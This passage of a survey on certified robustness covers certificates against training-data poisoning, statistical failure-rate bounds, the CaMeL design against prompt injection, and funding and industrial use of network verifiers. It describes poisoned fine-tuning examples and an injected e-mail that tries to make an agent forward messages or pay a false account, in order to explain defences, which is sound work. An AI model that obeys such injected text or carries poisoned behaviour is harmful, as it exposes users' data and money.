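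One solution is to certify the tokens in order and use the smallest number of poisoned examples that any of them withstands as the certificate for the sequence. Suppose the first three tokens withstand 9, 15 and 4 poisoned examples. With four poisoned examples, the first token can't change, so the models predict the second token from the same text as before. The second token can't change either, and the same reasoning applies to the third, so the three-token sequence withstands four poisoned examples.

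Such certificates cover only a short part of an answer. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences, used to train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, into 20 shards. With the basic vote, they could certify an average of only about six tokens per answer as unchanged by one poisoned example.

But a changed word is often harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful output. In the earlier vote of 60 to 40, a harmful third answer with no votes would need at least 34 models to switch to it to win, whereas ten switches are enough to tie the other two answers. If only 33 models switched to the harmful answer, the other two would share 67 votes, so one of them would have at least 34.

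This second kind of certificate suits agents because their tool calls have a fixed form. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 shards and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. The guarantee is narrower for ordinary text, where it rules out one exact harmful sentence but not other wordings. It also covers only the fine-tuning data. Every model starts from the same pretrained network, so poison in the pretraining data could affect all 500 votes.

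Together, the 500 models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. But running them one after another on a single GPU raised the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running all 500 at once would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but require correspondingly more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of poisoned examples fell to 163.

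### Bounds on the rate of failure

A statistical certificate covers prompts drawn at random from a specified distribution, rather than prompts chosen by an attacker. A researcher samples prompts from the distribution, counts how often the model fails, and computes a confidence bound on the failure rate, using the same method that bounds a label's frequency in randomized smoothing.

If a model answers 1,000 random prompts without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the rate were 0.3% or more, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 tries would be at most 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The calculation works for a model of any size and needs only its answers. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois have produced certificates of this kind since 2024, including some that bound how often a model gives biased answers to prompts that differ only in the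 group of people they mention.

A bound on the failure rate over a distribution of prompts is a guarantee about average behavior. If the distribution contains a billion equally likely prompts, a failure rate of 0.3% means that three million of them fail, and an attacker needs to find only one. The bound also doesn't apply to prompts from another distribution. Adding known jailbreaks to the distribution makes the test more relevant to security, but a new jailbreak may still succeed much more often than the bound allows.

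The approach suits errors that nobody causes on purpose. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied harmless variations such as typing errors and changes in the format of a prompt. They wanted to bound how far such changes can move a model's score for a possible answer. With probability at least 1 − φ, the scores for all m prompts in a set move by less than

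C + √(V·m/φ),

where C is the largest average shift that random changes cause in the score for any of the prompts, and V is an upper limit on the variance. If V is 0.01 and φ is 5%, the second term is about 0.45 for one prompt but 4.5 for a hundred, so the bound becomes loose when it has to hold for many prompts at once.

The formula also implies that if random changes tend to push a score in one direction, subtracting a constant from the score makes C smaller without retraining the model. Zhou and colleagues tested such corrections on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. The corrections helped on some tasks but not on others, either because the random changes reduced robustness in a way that subtracting a constant could not fix, or because the changes made the model more robust and there was nothing to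 correct.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The remaining approach limits the consequences if the language model is fooled. It addresses prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that an agent will read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice in an e-mail and pay it. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

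1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find the e-mail, extract the account number and the amount, make the payment.
2. A second language model reads the e-mail and extracts the two values. It can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, runs the steps and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy.

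If the e-mail contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages, it has no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the e-mail. The e-mail can still supply a false account number. But the interpreter records that the number came from an untrusted source, and the policy can require the user's approval before money goes to an unknown account.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't cause an action that the policies forbid, whatever the second model outputs. This assumes that the user's request is honest, the interpreter has no bugs, and the policies are right. A web page can still cause the model to summarize it falsely, because this involves no forbidden action. If the policies require approval too often, users may also start approving everything.

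On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks are hard to plan because the right next step depends on what an e-mail or document contains, and CaMeL keeps that text away from the model that writes the program.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Models tested | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
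|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over text | up to GPT-4 | a few changed words, or suffixes that break when altered | up to 20 model runs per prompt for SmoothLLM, 1,000 for CluCERT |
| Voting on training data | 1 to 4 billion parameters | a limited number of poisoned examples | one model run per shard |
| Statistical bounds | 7 to 8 billion parameters in the 2026 study | random prompts from a stated distribution | many test runs, but only once |
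| CaMeL | large commercial models | forbidden actions caused by untrusted text | 7 percentage points fewer tasks completed, nearly three times the tokens |

These methods scale to large models much better than bounds computed inside a transformer do. The exception is the voting method for training data, which requires training and running a separate version of the model for each shard.

There is little public evidence that companies use any of these methods as certificates. Kumarappan and Mehrotra illustrate theirs with an invented organization, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the running time of their method as an open problem. Statistical bounds would be the easiest to adopt, since developers already test their models on samples of prompts and would only have to state the distribution and compute the bound. CaMeL would take more work, because a company would have to rebuild its agent around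 the interpreter and write a policy for every tool, but its guarantee doesn't weaken when someone finds a better way to fool the language model.

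## The size, funding and uses of the field

The number of people working on certified robustness, their funding and how engineers use their tools should show whether the field has shrunk, settled into formal methods or moved to language models. The evidence on all three is patchy. No published count of papers per year has turned up for the whole field, or for randomized smoothing or network verification separately, so its growth can't be compared with that of machine learning. Machine learning has grown so fast that a field could publish more papers every year and still make up a shrinking share of the research.

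### Papers, meetings and teams

Two reviews counted papers in narrower areas. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) covered 83 studies, and companies took part in 47 of them, so industry was already interested by 2019. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) covered 18 papers on checking networks that make sequences of decisions. More than half dated from 2022 or early 2023, which suggests growth at the time, but the sample is small and covers only one part of the field.

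The Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which hosts VNN-COMP, provides annual figures. It grew out of the FoMLAS and WOLVERINE workshops. The 2025 figures below come from *Preface* by Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), and the 2026 figures come from the description of that year's proceedings, *AI Verification*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 28 | 34 |
| Accepted papers | 13 | 17 |
| Competition papers | 4 | 4 |

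Submissions to the SAIV symposium rose by about a fifth from 2025 to 2026. The 13 papers of 2025 included a case study and four extended abstracts, so the number of full-length papers may have risen more, from eight to 17. But two years are too few to show a trend, and the 2026 symposium was part of a much larger gathering of logic conferences in Lisbon, which may have attracted extra submissions. SAIV also accepts papers on using AI to help with formal proofs, so the figures aren't limited to work on certifying networks.

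They also miss papers published elsewhere. In 2026, NeuralSAT's developers had papers at conferences on software engineering, computer vision and machine learning.

The team lists in the competition reports give another rough measure of the field's size. Kaulen and colleagues name 23 people behind the seven tools of 2025, and Ladner and colleagues name 34 behind the 13 tools of 2026. The α,β-CROWN team is the largest, with nine members. Seven of the eight people on its 2025 team still worked on the verifier in 2026, and six new members joined them. The lists show no sign of a recent decline in verification, but 34 people is a small community. The lists don't cover randomized smoothing, whose researchers have no reason to enter a contest between verifiers.

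### Researchers who moved and researchers who stayed

Several well-known researchers in the field have turned to language models. Aounon Kumar and Soheil Feizi helped prove the limits of randomized smoothing in 2020 and helped invent erase-and-check in 2023. Eric Wong, who developed certified training with Zico Kolter in 2018, later worked on SmoothLLM. Gagandeep Singh, the lead author of the DeepPoly paper, now produces statistical certificates for language models.

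Other researchers stayed with verification. Huan Zhang co-wrote the CROWN paper in 2018 and still leads the α,β-CROWN team with a student, Xiangru Zhong. Martin Vechev worked on DeepPoly in 2019 and on CTBench, a comparison of certified training methods, in 2025.

A paper on language models is weak evidence that its author has left certified robustness, because some researchers work on both. Kolter co-wrote the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing, the 2023 paper on the GCG attack against chatbots, and the 2024 paper on GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to transformers. Matt Fredrikson also co-wrote the GCG paper, but his 2026 network LipNeXt classifies images.

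These researchers are prominent and their work is easy to track, and a few selected cases cannot show a trend. To find one, somebody would have to trace everyone who published on certified robustness in, say, 2019, including the students who left research.

### Who pays for verification research

Much of the funding for VNN-COMP's organizers comes from the American government, and a good part of that comes from the military. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), which covers 2020 to 2022, credits the Air Force, the Navy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Assured Autonomy, a program of the defense research agency DARPA. The 2026 report again credits the Air Force and the NSF, as well as the German Research Foundation and a newer DARPA program called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR).

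These acknowledgements give no amounts. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same American grants, with identical contract numbers, so the later list is not evidence of new funding. It does show that military and science agencies have supported this work for at least six years.

Other sponsors pay for the competition's computers. In 2025 they were CEA-List, the French institute that develops PyRAT, and MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB. In 2026 the company SafeIntelligence replaced CEA-List. The sums are probably modest. A tool that used its full time limit on every problem in 2026 would run for 147.5 hours, so all 13 tools would need at most about 1,900 machine-hours, or 80 days on one machine. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless describe the cost as high, and they published their evaluation software partly so that teams could run tests on their own servers.

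### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors proposed a much larger role for proofs, which they called guaranteed safe AI. The group included Christian Szegedy, who had described adversarial examples in 2013, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings
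- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

A robustness certificate for an image classifier is a very small case of this. The world model contains only the images within a fixed distance of the original, and the specification requires the label to stay the same. In the full proposal, the world model might have to describe a power grid or a hospital, and the specification might limit the probability of serious harm.

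Critics doubt that anyone can build such models. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a proof about a real situation would need far more accurate data about its starting conditions than anyone is likely to have. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving an action biologically harmless would require knowledge far beyond current science, because researchers don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

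Supporters of the proposal accept that engineers rarely use formal methods today, but expect this to change as AI systems get better at mathematics and attackers become more dangerous. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, which resolves the objection about effort. Dickson's objection remains, because a better prover does not supply missing facts about the world, and even a flawless proof will not cover a way for harm to happen that the world model leaves out.

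Hatfield-Dodds favors using AI to write formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Software is easier to prove things about because programming languages have exact rules, so a model of a program can be exact too.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme with similar aims. The programme began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and is due to end in late 2027.

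ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". It set aside £18 million for one non-profit organization to develop the machine learning the plan needed.

ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each new leading model had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have the abilities that ARIA had meant to pay a special team to develop. Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, later succeeded him as director. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million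 to tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together.

ARIA also dropped the programme's planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity the priority. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, as of December 2026, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break what they build.

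The £59 million is therefore good evidence that governments will pay for formal proofs about software, but weaker evidence of support for certifying neural networks, which are now a small part of the plan. Ammann still wants the new tools to store and check proofs about neural controllers, such as a network that keeps a power grid stable. Edoardo Manino, one of VNN-COMP's organizers, is working with ARIA and the University of Birmingham on such controllers.

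### Lyapunov certificates for neural controllers

A controller reads the state x of a machine, such as the position and speed of a drone, and computes a command u for its motors. If the controller is a neural network π, then u = π(x), and the resulting motion is dx/dt = f(x, u). The engineer wants to know that the drone will settle at its target from every starting state in some region, but test flights can cover only a few of those states.

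A Lyapunov function, named after a Russian mathematician of the nineteenth century, can settle the question for all of them. It assigns each state a number V(x), which behaves like the height of a marble in a bowl. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every path the machine can take:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every state x in the region other than the target.

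The left side is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. If it is always negative, and the states where V is below some level c all lie inside the region, then we know what happens to a machine that starts in one of those states without calculating its path. V will stay below c and keep falling as the machine moves toward the target.

Take a machine with a single number x as its state and the motion dx/dt = x + u. Without a controller, x moves away from zero faster and faster. A network with two ReLUs can prevent this by computing

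u = 2·ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x),

which equals −2x. With V = x², the rate of change is 2x·(x + u) = −2x². This is negative for every x except zero, so V is a valid Lyapunov function.

A verifier has to prove the same conclusion using bounds. For x between 0.5 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −2 and −1, and x + u between −1.5 and 0. The upper limit is not below zero, so the proof fails. If the verifier splits the range at 0.75, the upper limits become −0.25 and −0.5, and the proof succeeds on both halves.

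In this example, an interval from a to b works whenever b is less than 2a. Ten such intervals can cover every state from 0.001 to 1, but no finite number of them reaches zero, because the rate of change shrinks to zero there. Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving a small area around the target out of the proof. The VNN-COMP benchmark LSNC-ReLU, for instance, requires proofs only on ring-shaped regions where V lies between two positive numbers.

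The limited precision of real hardware is another reason to leave out the centre. Manino explains that a digital controller rounds its measurements and commands, so near the target there can be a "dead zone" where it cannot make a small enough correction. The machine may then hover near the target without settling on it, and a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic would be wrong.

Finding V is usually the hard part. Engineers can train a second neural network to serve as V and check it with a verifier. If the check fails, the counterexample shows where V needs more training. Mistakes in training don't undermine the guarantee, because it comes only from the final check.

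### Why controllers suit verifiers

Controllers often have few inputs, so a verifier can split the input region, as it does for the collision-avoidance networks. The state in LSNC-ReLU has six numbers, so cutting each range into ten pieces gives a million boxes, which a GPU can handle. In practice a verifier needs far fewer boxes for most controllers, because it splits only where the bounds are too loose.

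Control problems also avoid the main objection to norm balls, because the inputs in the proof are the states the machine can be in, which an engineer has to specify anyway. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, requires a proof over the entire range of states in simple control tasks, instead of a small area around each of a few examples. The proof concerns safety rather than stability, and must show that the machine never leaves a set of safe states once it is inside.

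The LSNC-ReLU benchmark models a drone's motion in two dimensions with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. This network, the controller and the Lyapunov function V together have only 275 parameters. A proof for the benchmark applies to the approximate model, so any claim about the drone itself would also need a limit on the model's error.

### Proofs about a controller over time

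Researchers can prove properties of a network in a control loop by using a Lyapunov function or by following every possible path forward in time. In the second method, a verifier starts with a box of initial states, bounds the network's commands for that box, calculates every state the machine could reach by the next command, and repeats.

Errors in the bounds accumulate from step to step. In one test problem, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes, and its network gives a new command every tenth of a second. If each of the 50 steps widened the bounds by an unnecessary 10%, the final bounds would be about 117 times too wide.

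The yearly ARCH-COMP event compares tools for such problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of its neural-controller category. Four tools took part, one fewer than in 2025, on the same 12 benchmarks. Eight of the report's 13 authors also worked on tools in VNN-COMP 2026, so the two events draw largely on the same people.

The networks are tiny, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Even so, the tools had to divide many of the starting regions into smaller boxes. The table shows some of the proofs by CROWN-Reach, a tool related to α,β-CROWN and from the same group.

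| Problem | Starting boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 25 | 22 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 640 | 135 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 225 | 67 |
| Quadrotor drone | 1,024 | 3,466 |

Training affects how easily a controller can be verified, as it does for image classifiers. The robust navigation controller needed 25 boxes, while the standard one needed 640. JuliaReach, another of the four tools, could verify only the robust controller.

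In several problems, the property being checked was false, which is also useful to know. One benchmark places a collision-avoidance system in a simulated encounter between two aircraft. The tools checked four starting rates of descent with a simulated pilot who always chose the middle permitted acceleration. They proved that the aircraft stayed apart at the two slower rates and found a dangerous approach at the two faster ones. When the pilot chose the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent was safe. Checking the network alone could not have shown this, because the danger depends on what the pilot and the aircraft do after each instruction.

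The results also show how much a verdict depends on the model of the system. In a problem about balancing a pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller works, but a third tool, immrax, found a counterexample for the same network. Immrax assumed that the controller adjusts its command continuously, while the others assumed that it holds each command for a fixed time. Each answer can be correct for its own model, but only one of the models can match a given machine. Dickson raises the same problem on a larger scale in his objection to guaranteed safe AI.

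Progress here has been slow. The tools proved and disproved almost exactly the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. Nobody has solved the spacecraft docking problem, because its safety rule is nonlinear. CORA succeeded on the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, which requires very frequent commands, only after shrinking the range of each starting value to 40% of its original size. Sasaki and colleagues reused the benchmarks partly because these problems were still open, and they want larger networks and more complicated machines in future.

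### Industrial trials

Several companies and public laboratories have tried verifiers on their own problems, mostly as research. The aircraft industry has the longest history with them. But the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 were prototypes. Researchers still test verifiers on them largely because they are convenient, so their use is little evidence of what aircraft carry today.

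Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark for networks that estimate how long a part, such as a bearing or a pump, will last. The networks read sensor measurements taken over a period of time and have between 400 and 800 inputs. Most of the properties allow only a limited change:

- If between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay within set limits.
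- If the measurements shift steadily in one direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
- If the measurements lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a certain range too.

The second and third kinds of property come from knowledge of how parts wear out and do not involve attackers. A wrong estimate could lead an airline to service a part too late or waste money by replacing it too early.

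Collins says that aviation authorities will require strong evidence before they approve safety-critical functions that use machine learning, and that checking a network's robustness is a crucial step. In 2023, Collins and the European aviation regulator, EASA, published a joint report on using formal methods to do this. This is the most serious of the industrial examples because a regulator is involved. However, the benchmark is still a trial, which Collins presents as a realistic case for future aircraft systems.

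Power grids are another candidate application. Operators repeatedly solve an optimization problem to decide how much each generator should produce, and a neural network can predict the solution much faster than a conventional program can. But the prediction may break physical limits, so researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory built a benchmark in which a verifier must bound the worst violation as demand varies. It checks that power flowing into and out of each point balances, that no line carries too much, and that generators and voltages stay within their limits.

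These networks have between 22 and 402 inputs. The part that measures violations uses sines, cosines and products, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers acknowledge that the benchmark's changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws, so an operator could not yet use a proof to determine what can happen on a real power grid.

Verification problems in computer systems involve less physics. The NN4Sys benchmark includes networks that predict where a record lies in a database and networks that choose the quality of a video stream. A bound on the database network's error limits how far the program might have to search. The original database design used several small networks, one of which selected which of the others to run, and verifiers could not easily handle that selection. NN4Sys uses a single larger network instead, so even here a proof covers a substitute for the original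 system.

Manino describes a use of bound propagation in cryptography, where the bounds are useful even when there is no property of the network's output to prove. Some encryption schemes let a company run a neural network on a customer's data without being able to read it. These schemes mainly add and multiply, so the company has to replace each ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range. Outside that range, the polynomial can grow very quickly, and the result may become impossible to decrypt. Developers usually choose the range by testing sample inputs, which can miss a rare large value. Manino and collaborators instead use bound propagation to find a range that no permitted input can exceed, and design encrypted networks that provably avoid this failure.

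### Verifiers in commercial software

The clearest step from research toward ordinary engineering is MATLAB's support for the verifier α,β-CROWN, available since the first release of 2026 through an add-on to MathWorks' deep-learning software. The MathWorks example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* checks that one collision-avoidance network reports no conflict whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. The verifier splits the input ranges, as it does in VNN-COMP.

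Using a verifier still takes some expertise. In this example, the engineer has to rescale the network and its inputs to match the competition's version, export the result to the ONNX format, and set more than a dozen options to values that the α,β-CROWN team worked out for this benchmark. An engineer with a new network would have to find suitable settings without that help.

MathWorks wouldn't have added this feature unless it expected some customers to want it, and it has helped pay for VNN-COMP for two years. Both facts support the view that verification has become an established specialty with standard tools. They don't show how many customers use the feature or whether any have relied on it to get a product approved. Neither the MATLAB example nor the trials in aviation and power systems documents a certified product whose approval depended on a proof about a neural network.
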